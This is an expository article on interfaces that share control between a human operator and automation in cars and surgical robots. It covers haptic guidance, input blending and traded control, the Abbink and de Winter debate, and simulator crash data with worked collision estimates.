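# Interfaces that guide a human operator of a semi-autonomous machine and leave the final say with the person

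## What it means to guide an operator without taking over

A guiding interface is a control or display that shows the operator of a partly automated machine what the machine's software would do and makes that action a little easier, while leaving the operator free to do something else. Most of the research deals with cars. A steering wheel may pull gently toward the middle of the lane, or an accelerator pedal may press back against the foot as the car ahead gets closer. Surgeons use related devices. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes a robotic arm for bone surgery that the surgeon moves by hand and that resists only when the cutting tool begins to leave the planned region. Engineers call cues felt as force or touch haptic. The designers of these devices intend the operator to keep final authority, meaning the power to override the machine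 in practice as well as in principle.

Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist riding near the right-hand edge of the road. The car has a lane-keeping system that pulls the wheel lightly toward the lane centre, which is the system's reference, or the path it recommends. The driver steers left to leave the cyclist an extra metre, and the wheel pulls back to the right, toward the bicycle. Because the pull is light, the driver holds against it, passes, and lets the wheel return. In the vocabulary of the field, the driver has overruled the guidance, and there was a conflict for a few seconds while the driver and the system pushed the same control in opposite directions.

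The car was working as designed when its guidance system held the lane centre. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, treat this clash between driver and system as inherent in lane-keeping guidance, since staying in the lane and moving out of it are opposite goals. Switching the guidance off whenever the driver signals would avoid the clash, but drivers sometimes forget to signal.

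### Five arrangements

A pull on the wheel is only one way to connect this driver with this software. The same sensors and computed path could work with any of the five arrangements below.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What happens when the driver steers out around the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Signals a problem and leaves the response to the driver | A buzzer sounds near the line; the steering feels and works as usual |
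| Guidance | Applies a force or other cue that shows what it would do and makes that action easier | The wheel pulls back, but the car goes where the driver holds the wheel |
| Input blending | Mixes its own command with the driver's after the driver has given it | The car moves out less than the driver steered |
| Traded control | Does the steering itself for a time, then gives it back | The driver takes over the steering, passes, and hands it back |
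| Blocking or replacing | Stops the driver's input from taking effect, or substitutes its own | The car does what the system commands, whatever the driver does |

A lane-departure buzzer warns the driver only that the car is near the line. A guiding steering wheel pulls in the direction the driver should steer, and it can pull harder as the error grows. A light or vibration also counts as guidance if it indicates an action, such as which way to steer, rather than only raising an alarm.

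When the cue is a force, the interface usually uses haptic shared control. The person and the system both apply force to one control, whose position remains the direct input to the machine. In the example car, the steering wheel has an unbroken connection to the road wheels, so the driver feels the system's force through the wheel and has the final say over steering. Abbink and colleagues note that people can very quickly ignore such a force by staying relaxed, resist it by stiffening their arms, or amplify it by giving way. The idea goes back at least to Rosenberg's 1993 virtual fixtures, which are simulated surfaces that keep an operator's hand out of forbidden regions. Griffiths and Gillespie later described the automotive version as a virtual spring between the steering wheel and a moving home position.

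Input blending needs a car whose steering wheel has no fixed mechanical link to the road wheels. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, write the mixture as

u = λ·uₐ + (1 − λ)·u_d, with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1,

where u is the command that reaches the road wheels, uₐ the system's command, u_d the driver's, and λ the system's share of authority. Say that the driver's movement calls for 4 degrees of left lock, the system calls for none, and λ is 0.25. The road wheels turn 3 degrees. The driver could make up the difference by steering further, but if λ rises to 1 no amount of steering has any effect. This is why both Marcano and colleagues and the 2018 paper by Abbink and colleagues place final authority in blended steering with the automation. With a small, fixed λ that verdict sounds too strong, because the driver can compensate. It holds wherever the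 software can change λ, and the driver may not notice the change: blending hides the system's activity unless the designer adds some feedback to reveal it.

Adaptive cruise control is a familiar example of traded control. It holds the distance to the car ahead until the driver brakes or switches it off. The term applies to individual tasks, so a car with adaptive cruise control and a steering wheel that guides the driver uses traded control for speed and shared control for steering.

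Automatic emergency braking is harder to classify. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) counts it as a variant of traded control in which the system activates itself and overrides the person. That category is too broad for judging whether a driver is in control, because a driver who presses a button to hand over the steering has made a decision, while a driver whose car brakes on its own has not and may be unable to cancel the braking. Systems can also block the driver more gradually, as when a speed limiter cuts engine power so that the car cannot exceed the limit.

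A guidance system can end up replacing the operator without any change of hardware. This depends on the level of haptic authority, which is how strongly the control resists being moved away from the position the system recommends. If the level is so high that the driver can no longer turn the wheel away from that position, Abbink and colleagues observe, the guiding wheel has become an automatic controller, though the driver may still be able to switch it off. An accelerator pedal is different because it pushes in only one direction. If it is too stiff to press, the driver cannot accelerate, but the system does not drive the car either, so nobody controls the speed.

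### Sharing and trading

The distinction between sharing and trading control comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) study of remotely operated undersea machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. A computer that shares control may extend what the person can do, as power steering does, or take on part of the person's workload. A computer that trades control may stand by as a backup or replace the person altogether.

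The meanings of these terms changed over time. Sheridan later applied "shared control" to a person who supervises some variables and directly controls others. Inagaki added partitioning, in which, for instance, the driver steers while the system works the pedals. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists now use the phrase for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human matters.

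Abbink and colleagues proposed their 2018 definition of shared control to settle how the term is used. They wrote that humans and robots are "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" to perform a dynamic task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. Marcano and colleagues take "congruently" to mean continuously and on the same specific task, which rules out both trading and partitioning. In driving, the perception-action cycle is the loop of seeing the car drift, turning the wheel, seeing the result and correcting again. A warning may help the driver see a problem and prompt them to act, but the driver then decides and steers unaided, so warnings and decision aids fall outside the definition.

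Stability augmentation fails the last condition, that either party could do the task alone. Some military aircraft are aerodynamically unstable and cannot fly without a computer making rapid corrections that no pilot could make. The pilot and computer work at the same time, but on different tasks. The definition excludes anti-lock brakes and electronic stability programs for the same reason. The boundary is not entirely clear, since the definition still includes exoskeletons and robotic prostheses, which also let people do what their bodies could not do unaided.

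A system can meet the definition of shared control without giving the human the final say. Input blending meets it, and so, arguably, does a guiding wheel that a weaker driver cannot turn. Conversely, a lamp that indicates "steer left" is guidance but would not count as shared control. Final authority therefore has to be shown separately. So does meaningful human control, a broader ethical standard that requires a system to respond to the relevant people's reasons and its behaviour to be traceable to a responsible person.

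Abbink and colleagues add a principle to the definition that is more useful to a designer: each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting for the vehicle's motion to reveal it. The guiding wheel meets this principle when the car passes the cyclist, because the driver immediately feels the system's input through the wheel. A blended wheel without feedback does not, because the driver learns of the system's contribution only when the car passes closer to the bicycle than intended.

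### Why people who supervise automation lose track of it

Guidance keeps the driver's hands busy on purpose, to avoid the problems that arise when operators hand a task over and only watch. De Winter and colleagues list six pitfalls of automation: loss of awareness of the situation and of the system's mode, loss of skill, unbalanced mental workload, behavioural adaptation, misuse and disuse. Researchers have studied these pitfalls mostly in traded control.

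Steering forces a driver to keep watching the road, but a driver who only supervises can glance at it now and then, and so may miss a cyclist, or see the cyclist without realizing that the car will soon have to move over. The supervisor must also keep track of what the car is doing. A modern car runs lane keeping, emergency braking and other functions at the same time, and some of them switch on and off by themselves. A driver who thinks lane keeping is on when it has switched off will act on that belief and make a mistake. Still, some studies found better awareness in automated driving than in manual driving, apparently because motivated drivers used their spare attention to look around.

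Over-reliance, which is listed under misuse, tends to grow when a system performs well, because a system that rarely fails is easy to mistake for one that never fails. In an experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, drivers in a take-over scenario braked later when the automation had been fully reliable than when it had worked half the time, possibly because they expected it to handle the situation. The worst case is a silent failure, an error without warning, because a supervisor who has stopped checking has no other way to notice it.

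Skill loss is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. In a laboratory study that Ammons and colleagues published in 1958, participants learned to keep a model aeroplane level and on target. When they returned after one or two years, they performed worse than at the end of training, then recovered in about fifteen minutes. That is soon enough for a pilot with a simulator session booked, but not for a driver who has two seconds to react. The evidence linking automation to skill loss is correlational. Short-haul pilots, who land more often, flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots, but the two groups flew different types of aircraft.

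Another pitfall is that workload can jump from almost nothing to too much when the automation disengages. Behavioural adaptation means that people act differently because they have the support. When ships acquired radar, for example, their crews sailed faster, which cancelled part of the safety gain. Disuse means that people don't use help that would have been worthwhile, often because it annoys them. Some drivers give this reason for switching off lane-keeping assistance. Guidance can also have these problems, and those who favour sharing control and those who favour trading it disagree mainly about how well guidance reduces them.

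### Four guidelines, and how far the evidence reached

Misuse and disuse can feed on themselves. Abbink and colleagues take up an argument by the human factors researcher John Lee: if pilots make errors because they have lost practice and lean on an imperfect autopilot, managers may respond by automating still more, and the pilots lose still more practice. To break the cycle they drew on older advice, notably Donald Norman's and Charles Billings's, and reduced it to four guidelines. The human operator should

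1. always remain in control, but be able to experience or initiate smooth shifts between levels of automation;
2. receive continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits lie;
3. interact with the automation continuously;
4. gain something from it, in better performance, lower workload or both.

Haptic shared control seems to satisfy the first three guidelines almost by construction. The force on the wheel is continuous feedback, resisting or yielding to it is continuous interaction, and the operator stays in control as long as the force never exceeds what a human can produce. Whether it satisfies the second guideline deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A driver can feel from a pull toward the lane centre which path the system is aiming for, but not that the system doesn't account for cyclists, which is the limit that matters here.

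Only measurement can show whether a design meets the fourth guideline, and in 2011 the results were good but limited. Experiments had found faster and more accurate control, often with less effort, and a few had found less demand on the eyes. Most compared guidance with unaided driving rather than with other forms of automation, and they generally assumed that the system computing the reference was perfect. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged that there was little experimental evidence on trust, over-reliance, dependency and the retention of skill over long use. They expected guidance to help people keep their skills and catch errors, but said this was unproven. In 2018 Abbink and colleagues wrote that solid evidence for an advantage over traded control was still lacking, because they and other groups tended to test systems only on the tasks they were designed for.

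### The horse and the rider

Much of this thinking draws on the image of a horse and rider. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a NASA memorandum, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) compare two people crossing a crowded, wooded park. A cyclist who is late for an appointment must stop every time to read the map. A policeman on horseback doesn't have to stop, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself, and he can feel what it is doing through the seat and the reins even while looking elsewhere. The rider can loosen the reins to give the horse more freedom or tighten them to command it more directly, and stays physically in the loop either way.

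Flemisch and his co-authors cautioned that horses are imperfect, that riding takes substantial training, and that it would be premature to expect a machine as capable as a horse. They left open whether loose and tight rein should be two distinct modes or the ends of a continuum, and what the transitions between them should feel like.

De Winter objects, in his half of the 2022 debate, that the metaphor comes with no suggestions for putting it into practice. He adds that riding is difficult and has one of the worst injury records of any recreation. His first objection is mostly fair, since the memorandum contains no rule for computing a force and no stiffness value. It does describe a side-mounted control stick with active force feedback as a starting point, and a firm grip as a possible signal that the operator is taking back the lead. Others built on these ideas. In a flight simulator that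 Abbink and colleagues describe, a sustained firm input moved the pilot from loose rein to tight rein. Despite its name, loose rein was the mode in which the stick held more stiffly to the system's recommendation. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* reports further prototypes and pilot data for what had by then become the H-Mode.

The comparison with a horse is weakest in how each responds to the cyclist, a point de Winter does not pursue. A horse would have seen the cyclist and gone around without being told. The lane-keeping wheel pulls toward the bicycle because its reference includes only the lane, and more feedback through the wheel would not correct that.

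## When to guide, and when to warn, hand over or take over

A designer who learns that a lane-keeping system pulls the steering wheel toward cyclists has several ways to respond. The car could warn the driver and leave the steering alone. It could keep pulling, but weakly enough that the driver can override it with little effort. It could do all the steering on roads without cyclists and hand control back to the driver on roads with them, or it could steer around cyclists by itself and ignore the driver's steering. The choice depends on how often the software is wrong, how quickly a person can correct it, and how much harm people do when they correct it needlessly.

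Abbink and de Winter, researchers at Delft University of Technology, argued over this choice in front of their students for about ten years. De Winter and colleagues published the debate in *Ergonomics* in 2022, with co-author Petermeijer as a kind of referee. It covers only cars and focuses mainly on haptic shared control and traded control.

### Abbink's case for sharing

Abbink's argument has four premises.

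1. Outside a few limited settings, cars will need human input for a long time, and often at short notice.
2. Manufacturers leave the driver responsible when the automation fails, so the driver must be able to step in at any moment.
3. People who only supervise are bad at stepping in, because of the six pitfalls of automation.
4. The same software can act through the steering wheel instead, which keeps the driver active and lets them feel what the system is about to do.

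He concludes that cars should share control with their drivers for as long as the drivers are responsible. He also accepts that traded control is the best solution once a system is reliable enough for its manufacturer to take responsibility while it is active.

To support the first premise, Abbink points out that an aircraft took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947, and that airliners still carry two pilots. Trading control works in aviation, he says, because airlines select, train and pair their pilots, who follow strict procedures and usually have time to sort out a problem. A driver has no co-pilot or checklist and may have only a second or two to respond.

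The fourth premise is the weakest. Petermeijer calls it plausible but says there is little evidence for it, since a driver who uses guidance for a long time may keep their hands on the wheel but stop paying attention. There is also a gap between the second premise and the conclusion, because legal responsibility determines who gets the blame for a crash, not which arrangement produces the fewest crashes. Abbink has good reason to worry about blame, citing a study in which people blamed the driver, rather than the manufacturer or the legislator, for a crash that followed a sudden automation failure. But a legislator could remove that unfairness by making the manufacturer liable, without changing the steering wheel.

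### De Winter's case for trading

De Winter thinks that keeping a person in the loop leaves room for human error. He attributes most fatal road accidents to drivers who did not look, misjudged something or broke the rules, and a driver with a guiding wheel can still do any of these. Guidance slightly improves routine driving, but mainly in tasks such as holding a lane, which a machine does better alone.

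De Winter thinks guidance also has problems of its own. Drivers and the system will still conflict over the wheel, because no software can predict drivers' intentions well enough to prevent every conflict. Drivers also can't always tell from the wheel whether the system is on, because a car that is already following the reference closely needs hardly any force. The failures guidance is supposed to protect people from, such as a complete loss of sensing just before a bend, are rare. When they occur, investigators examine them, and engineers can then remove the cause. He therefore wants to compare total crashes under each arrangement, taking into account the crashes that automation prevents.

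He cites a precedent from Sheridan, who noted that designers keep the operators of high-speed trains and nuclear power plants out of the control loop in critical situations because people can be slow and unreliable. Petermeijer rejects one part of the argument, its use of accident statistics. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so as long as a car works as designed, the driver gets the blame, and a high share of accidents is almost automatically put down to "human error".

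Abbink and de Winter also disagree about whether emergency braking belongs in the debate. Abbink excludes it because it acts only when a collision is perhaps 0.8 seconds away, too late for any driver to respond, and because nobody holds down the accelerator trusting the car to stop. De Winter accuses him of protecting his thesis by excluding the counterexample. Abbink is right about the definition, since shared control covers tasks that either the person or the machine could do alone. But a designer still has to decide what the car should do in that last second, and emergency braking shows that the car should sometimes act without the driver.

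### Petermeijer's resolution

According to Petermeijer, De Winter and Abbink disagree because they have different roads in mind. De Winter assumes surroundings that automation can already handle or soon will, while Abbink assumes surroundings where it will keep making mistakes. Petermeijer prefers traded control on simple roads, provided the car has safeguards such as the ability to bring itself to safety. There the system can ask the driver to take over well in advance, and drivers with plenty of time seldom make mistakes. In more complex traffic, the system's limits are poorly defined and trouble may come without warning, so he prefers a driver who is already steering.

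Petermeijer illustrates this with three hypothetical curves of performance against environmental complexity, based on what he expects and not on measurements. Traded control performs best on simple roads and gets worse as complexity increases. Shared control performs well over a wider range, but in a city centre with mixed traffic the driver has to switch even the guidance off. Manual driving performs best at moderate complexity, because drivers get drowsy on simple roads and overloaded on very complex ones.

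In one relevant test-track experiment, Petermeijer and his colleagues compared traded and shared control using the same control software. The software's path passed close to a parked car. Drivers under traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers under shared control could correct the path with the system still on, but felt the wheel push back. The drivers preferred shared control, though Petermeijer expects that either having to take over or feeling the wheel push back could annoy people enough that they stop using the system.

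Complexity is a reasonable explanation of the disagreement, but it is hard to use as a design criterion because a simple situation can suddenly become complex, as when a lorry stops across a motorway. Petermeijer similarly argues that nobody knows in advance how much time a driver in a city will have, so he would keep the driver's hands on or near the wheel there under either arrangement. The time available and the rate of errors are more useful to a designer, because experimenters can at least vary them.

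### With one second to react

De Winter's strongest evidence is a simulator study of emergency steering. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) split 48 people aged 20 to 30 into three groups of 16. Participants steered a car along the middle of their lane at a constant 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came out from the right and stopped about 17 metres ahead, leaving roughly one second to avoid it. The system then steered left around it.

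In one group, the software disconnected the steering wheel from the road wheels during this manoeuvre. These drivers could feel the system steering and could turn the wheel themselves, but turning it had no effect on the car. In the other two groups, the steering wheel still worked, and a motor pulled it toward the angle the system had chosen. If a driver held the wheel 30 degrees away from that angle, the motor pushed back with about 3 newton-metres in the weak-guidance group and nearly 10 in the strong-guidance group.

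Each driver met eight obstacles that the system steered around. In the last trial, the system failed without warning. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call idle automation. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear, which they call adversarial automation.

| Arrangement | Collisions when the system worked as intended | Collisions when it did nothing | Collisions when it swerved wrongly |
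|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, driver disconnected | 0 of 128 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Strong guidance | 6 of 128 (4.7%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Weak guidance | 29 of 128 (22.7%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

Drivers tend to fight a wheel that turns suddenly in an emergency, and the weak motor let them spoil many manoeuvres that would have succeeded. When the system swerved wrongly, the same weakness saved five of eight drivers. Drivers with strong guidance said they recognised the wrong swerve but found it hard to overpower the wheel in time, so in practice they did not have the final say. The differences in the idle condition are in the same direction, but with eight drivers in each group they could easily be due to chance.

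### De Winter's calculation

De Winter used these results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies. If the automation is right in a share r of them, the expected number of collisions is

1,000 × [r·c + (1 − r)·w],

where c is the collision rate when the automation is right and w the rate when it swerves wrongly. He supposed that r is 99%. Taking over then gives 990 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 collisions. Strong guidance gives 990 × 0.047 + 10 × 0.875, or about 55, and weak guidance 990 × 0.227 + 10 × 0.375, or about 228. Nearly all the collisions under guidance happen when the automation is right and the driver interferes.

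De Winter adds that taking over would still cause the fewest collisions if the automation were right only 75% of the time. That is correct, but the margin is small, with 250 collisions for takeover against 254 and 264 for the two kinds of guidance. Setting the expressions for takeover and weak guidance equal gives a crossover at r = 73.4%, below which weak guidance causes the fewest collisions. Strong guidance is never the best option, because it causes fewer collisions than takeover only below 72.7%, where weak guidance causes fewer than either.

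The ranking also depends on how the automation fails. If it fails by doing nothing, the same method ranks takeover first above about 84%, strong guidance first between 58% and 84%, and weak guidance first below 58%. These figures are rough because each failure rate is based on eight drivers. For example, seven collisions in eight are compatible with a true rate as low as 47%, and that rate alone would move the crossover between takeover and strong guidance from 73% to 92%. The ranking at 99% would hold because it depends mostly on the 128 intended manoeuvres in each group.

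The main weakness of the calculation is its assumption that wrong swerves make up a fixed share of emergencies. In the experiment, they happened on a clear road, with no emergency until the system created one. A system might handle 99 out of 100 real emergencies perfectly and still swerve for shadows, so the designer should count false swerves separately. Compared with weak guidance, taking over prevents about 0.23 collisions in each real emergency and causes 0.625 more in each false swerve. It therefore reduces collisions overall only if there are fewer than about 36 false swerves for every 100 real emergencies. If a driver met one real emergency every 100,000 km (an invented figure), the car could swerve wrongly no more than once in about 276,000 km.

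De Winter's 99% is also an assumption. The simulated automation avoided every obstacle in the takeover group because the experimenters gave it a correct path and ignored the driver's input, so the zero in the table is partly due to the set-up. A real system would sometimes see the pedestrian late or choose an escape route that another car was about to use. The calculation also treats all collisions as equally bad, although a head-on crash with a car is likely to have very different consequences from hitting a deer.

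The participants were also atypical. They were young, knew that obstacles would appear, steered manually between emergencies and had been told to keep their hands on the wheel. All this should have made them quick to respond. But the experimenters had also told them that the automation would always help, which must have made the faults more surprising. It is hard to say how these two effects would shift the ranking on a real road.

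Finally, the calculation leaves out the time between emergencies. In the experiment the guidance was off until an obstacle appeared, so it could not keep drivers alert, as Abbink hopes, or annoy them or tempt them to drive faster, as de Winter fears. The result is good evidence about what to do with the steering wheel in the last second before a collision, but only weak evidence about continuous guidance.

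### With four seconds to react

Guidance did much better in another simulator experiment at the University of Michigan. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) asked 11 people to steer a simulated military vehicle along a winding track at 10 metres per second. Each run had ten obstacles on the centreline, which became visible 40 metres ahead, giving the driver about four seconds to react. The participants knew that in each run the experimenters hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the automation.

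The study compared five ways of dividing control between the driver and the automation. In one baseline the driver steered alone, and in the other the automation did. In "Autopilot" the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In "Active Safety" the driver steered until the system predicted a collision and took control of the steering wheel, which stayed connected and in the driver's hands. In haptic shared control both could steer throughout, and the automation's motor was weak enough for the driver to overpower.

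| Arrangement | Both could detect the obstacle | Only the automation could | Only the driver could | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Driver alone | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | not applicable | 66 of 330 (20%) |
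| Automation alone | 0 of 24 | not applicable | 6 of 6 | 6 of 30 (20%) |

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control supported the best overall team performance. The collision data support this only weakly, because the overall difference between the three combined arrangements was not statistically significant. Active Safety stands out because drivers using it hit 19 obstacles when only the automation had information about them. The system tried to steer around something the drivers could not see, and they often refused to let go. The steering data are better evidence for guidance over Autopilot. With guidance, the vehicle began to move aside about 11.3 metres before the obstacle on average, against 10.4 metres under Autopilot, and it strayed less from the centreline while passing.

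Several differences between the two Michigan experiments together account for their opposite results, the most obvious being how much time drivers had. In one second they could do little more than grab the wheel, while in four seconds they could see the obstacle, feel what the system was doing and either help or give way.

They also differ in what the driver could contribute. In the emergency-steering experiment, the automation had already detected the obstacle whenever it worked as intended, so the driver could only interfere. On the obstacle course, the driver and the automation each had a 20% error rate and detected some obstacles that the other missed, which favours arrangements in which both can act. The automation's errors were also milder there, because it missed obstacles but never swerved into traffic, and the participants expected it to miss some.

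Lastly, the machine took over in different ways in the two experiments. Disconnecting the wheel removed the driver's interference completely. Active Safety had to overpower hands that were still on the wheel, which makes it closer to the strong guidance in the other experiment. Bhardwaj and co-workers acknowledge that their result might have been very different with the wheel disconnected. The obstacle course therefore gives a reason not to overpower a driver who is still steering, but it provides little evidence about taking over in the way de Winter recommends.

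De Winter's method can be applied to the obstacle course if we assume that the driver can see every obstacle. With haptic shared control, drivers hit 0.5% of the obstacles that both they and the automation could detect and 3% of those the automation missed. Automation alone hit every obstacle it failed to detect and no others. It therefore becomes the safer choice once it detects more than about 99.5% of obstacles. In the emergency experiment, where the automation failed by doing nothing, the comparable crossovers were 69% against weak guidance and 84% against strong guidance. The 99.5% figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because it rests on a single collision in 198. Still, the comparison shows that automation may have to be much more reliable to justify excluding a person who has time to help.

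The obstacle course results also give Abbink's side reason for caution. Drivers alone and automation alone avoided every obstacle they could detect, but together they hit a few that both could detect. A designer who adds guidance to a task that people already do nearly perfectly should expect some errors that neither the person nor the automation would make alone.

### Handing control back

The designer must decide how traded control ends. In *Highly Automated Driving*, Van Dintel (2019) tested whether guidance could make it easier for drivers to take back control. The experiment simulated Level 3 automation, in which the driver may attend to something else until the car signals them to take over. Earlier research had found that drivers needed from several seconds to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

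Thirty drivers played Angry Birds on a touch screen while a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. A beep and a flashing icon alerted them to a stationary car blocking the lane 5 or 7 seconds ahead. In one condition, all support ended as soon as the driver intervened, while in the other, the automation switched to a weaker setting and kept guiding the driver through the lane change. The drivers made 600 take-overs in total, ten each per condition.

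With guidance, drivers followed a steadier path, accelerated less sharply to the side and left the collision course earlier. But they passed closer to the stationary car, and their conflicts with the system were stronger when they had only 5 seconds. Van Dintel attributes this to the recommended manoeuvre, which always took 4 seconds to change lanes. Drivers needed about 2 of their 5 seconds to react, so the manoeuvre was unfinished when they reached the obstacle. In *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020) say the guidance slightly hindered drivers from taking the path they preferred. A published summary of the later article by van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *SAE Level-3 Automation*, describes the result more favourably, as an improvement in safety and driver performance, but also recommends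 guidance that adapts to the urgency of the situation and the driver's intentions.

Drivers hit the stationary car four times under traded control and once with guidance, but guidance can hardly explain the difference. Van Dintel reports that in all five cases the driver failed to react in time, and the two arrangements were identical until the driver intervened. A timing error also delayed the request by two seconds in 45 of the 150 less urgent take-overs under traded control, and van Dintel moved those cases to the urgent category. The safest conclusion is that guidance can steady drivers who have already responded, but that getting them to respond in time is a separate problem.

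### Making the choice

Both debaters argued from the cars of 2022, and neither had the crash figures needed to make the choice. Abbink cited almost 400 U.S. crashes involving cars with automated driving technology, reported by manufacturers between July 2021 and May 2022. De Winter replied that serious crashes were rare. Neither point settles the matter without the distance driven, so a designer needs crash rates for comparable roads. Cars whose drivers supervise and cars that have no driver need separate rates, because crashes in supervised cars reflect how well the car and driver work together, not what the automation can do alone. The rates also need to be recent because manufacturers keep changing the software.

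Warnings played only a small part in the debate, but they suit a system that is good at detecting danger and poor at choosing a response. They are known to be hard to time. If the system warns early, drivers get many false alarms and may stop trusting it, but if it waits until the danger is certain, they may have too little time to act. Guidance partly avoids this problem because its force can grow gradually instead of starting at a threshold.

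The harm a wrong action could do can also decide between two ways of taking over. Petermeijer explains that automatic emergency braking makes sense because it is fairly easy to establish that a crash is about to happen, and braking hard is then nearly always right. To swerve, the car must also detect what is in the next lane. A car with one second to act and unreliable information about its surroundings should not swerve by itself, and a gentle pull on the wheel will not help much either. The designer has to deal with such cases earlier, for example by making the car slow down where people may step into the road.

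The table is a starting point for that choice. Its boundaries are judgements based on the experiments above, and a designer should replace them with measurements from the actual system. For the cyclist who has been visible for several seconds, the table points to light guidance that the driver can easily resist, or to a warning if the system cannot determine which way to steer. If the same cyclist falls into the car's path one second ahead, the table points to automatic braking.

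| Choice | Reliability | Time available | Cost of a wrong action by the system | Who judges the case better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Detects danger well but often chooses the wrong response | Enough for the operator to look, decide and act | Too high to let the system act | The operator |
| Guide | Usually right, but cannot always tell when it is wrong | A few seconds, with the operator already at the controls | Acceptable if the operator can correct it in time | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |
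| Hand over the task, and later hand it back | Right throughout a defined setting, and able to foresee leaving it | About 10 seconds' notice or more, with a safe stop if nobody responds | Low within the setting | The system inside the setting, the operator outside it |
| Take over | Right in nearly all emergencies, with false activations much rarer than real ones | Too little for a person to respond | Lower than the cost of doing nothing | The system |

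## Choosing the reference the system guides toward

Light guidance suits a driver who has several seconds to pass a cyclist, but the designer still has to choose the path the wheel pulls toward. If that reference path leaves the cyclist more room than the lane centre does, the same motor at the same strength helps the driver pass instead of pulling the car toward the bicycle. An operator can do better than the reference by overruling it, but the guidance can't, as van Dintel's drivers found when the recommended lane change was too slow for the time they had.

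Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, describe an experiment that shows how a wrong reference hinders the operator. People moved the arm of a surgical robot along a wavy line while the robot restricted movement away from the line to varying degrees. Guidance made them more accurate, though not significantly faster. In two other tasks, they had to leave the line to reach a target beside it or to go around an area that it crossed. These detours represented cases where the software has put the path in the wrong place. In these tasks, stronger guidance slowed people down and slightly increased their errors.

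### Pulling toward a path or pushing away from a boundary

A ruler guides a pencil along a line and keeps it from slipping into the rest of the drawing. Rosenberg (1992), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, proposed similar computer-generated aids for operators of remote robots and called them virtual fixtures. A virtual fixture can be a surface, a force field or a sound, and can occupy the same space as a real object. He presented the idea to other robotics researchers in *Virtual fixtures as tools to enhance operator performance in telepresence environments* (1993).

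Rosenberg tested eight fixtures on a simple task. Participants wore an exoskeleton on their upper body, and a robot arm elsewhere in the laboratory followed their right hand. Watching through a video link, they moved a peg as fast as they could from one hole to another, 4 or 16 cm away. The surfaces they felt were acrylic sheets outside their view, which Rosenberg used instead of force-feedback motors because the motors' limits might have affected the results. The table gives average times for six of the fixtures.

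| Fixture | Time without it | Time with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal surface at the height of the holes | 1.62 s | 1.34 s | 17% |
| The same, with a wall that keeps the hand near the board | 1.62 s | 1.23 s | 24% |
| The same, with the wall angled to form a funnel toward the target | 1.62 s | 1.05 s | 35% |
| Horizontal surface with tones that rise from left to right | 1.54 s | 1.02 s | 34% |
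| Two funnels, with a tone just in front of the target | 1.54 s | 0.92 s | 41% |
| Surface under the other hand only | 1.27 s | 1.08 s | 15% |

Rosenberg reported that the two funnels and the tone together raised the index of performance by up to 70%. This index is the difficulty of a movement in bits divided by the time it takes. Surfaces alone raised it by at most 59%. He also reported that the best fixture cut movement time by 53%, but he divided the difference by the average of the two times. Measured against the unaided time, the reduction is 41%. Practice may explain part of the reduction, since six participants averaged 1.27 seconds without any fixture on the sixth day. Rosenberg retested one fixture in almost every session to correct for learning.

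The surfaces also helped in ways that did not depend on a better path. The horizontal surface saved people the effort of controlling vertical hand movements, which the robot's software already ignored, so it could not make the peg travel any straighter. The surface under the other hand gave participants a better sense of where the board was, though it did not guide the peg. A designer who is unsure of the right path can therefore still help the operator by providing something fixed to feel.

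Abbott and colleagues divide virtual fixtures into two types. Guidance fixtures help the operator move along a chosen path or surface, while forbidden-region fixtures keep the tool out of a chosen area and have no effect elsewhere. Rosenberg imagined a surgeon who operates through a robot and feels a virtual pane of glass inside the patient, with a groove along the planned incision. The groove is a guidance fixture that leads the scalpel along the cut, and the pane is a forbidden-region fixture that stops the scalpel from going too deep.

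To guide an operator along a path, the software needs information about what the operator should do, whereas a boundary requires only information about what to avoid. This makes a boundary the safer choice when several routes are equally good or when the operator has more information about the task than the software does. But a boundary gives no help until the operator is close to it, and then does not show which way to go around. A boundary that no amount of force can cross can also take away the operator's final say, for example by preventing a surgeon from cutting below the planned depth to stop bleeding. Abbott and colleagues note that the designer can make the boundary soft enough to push through, but they doubt whether this always makes sense.

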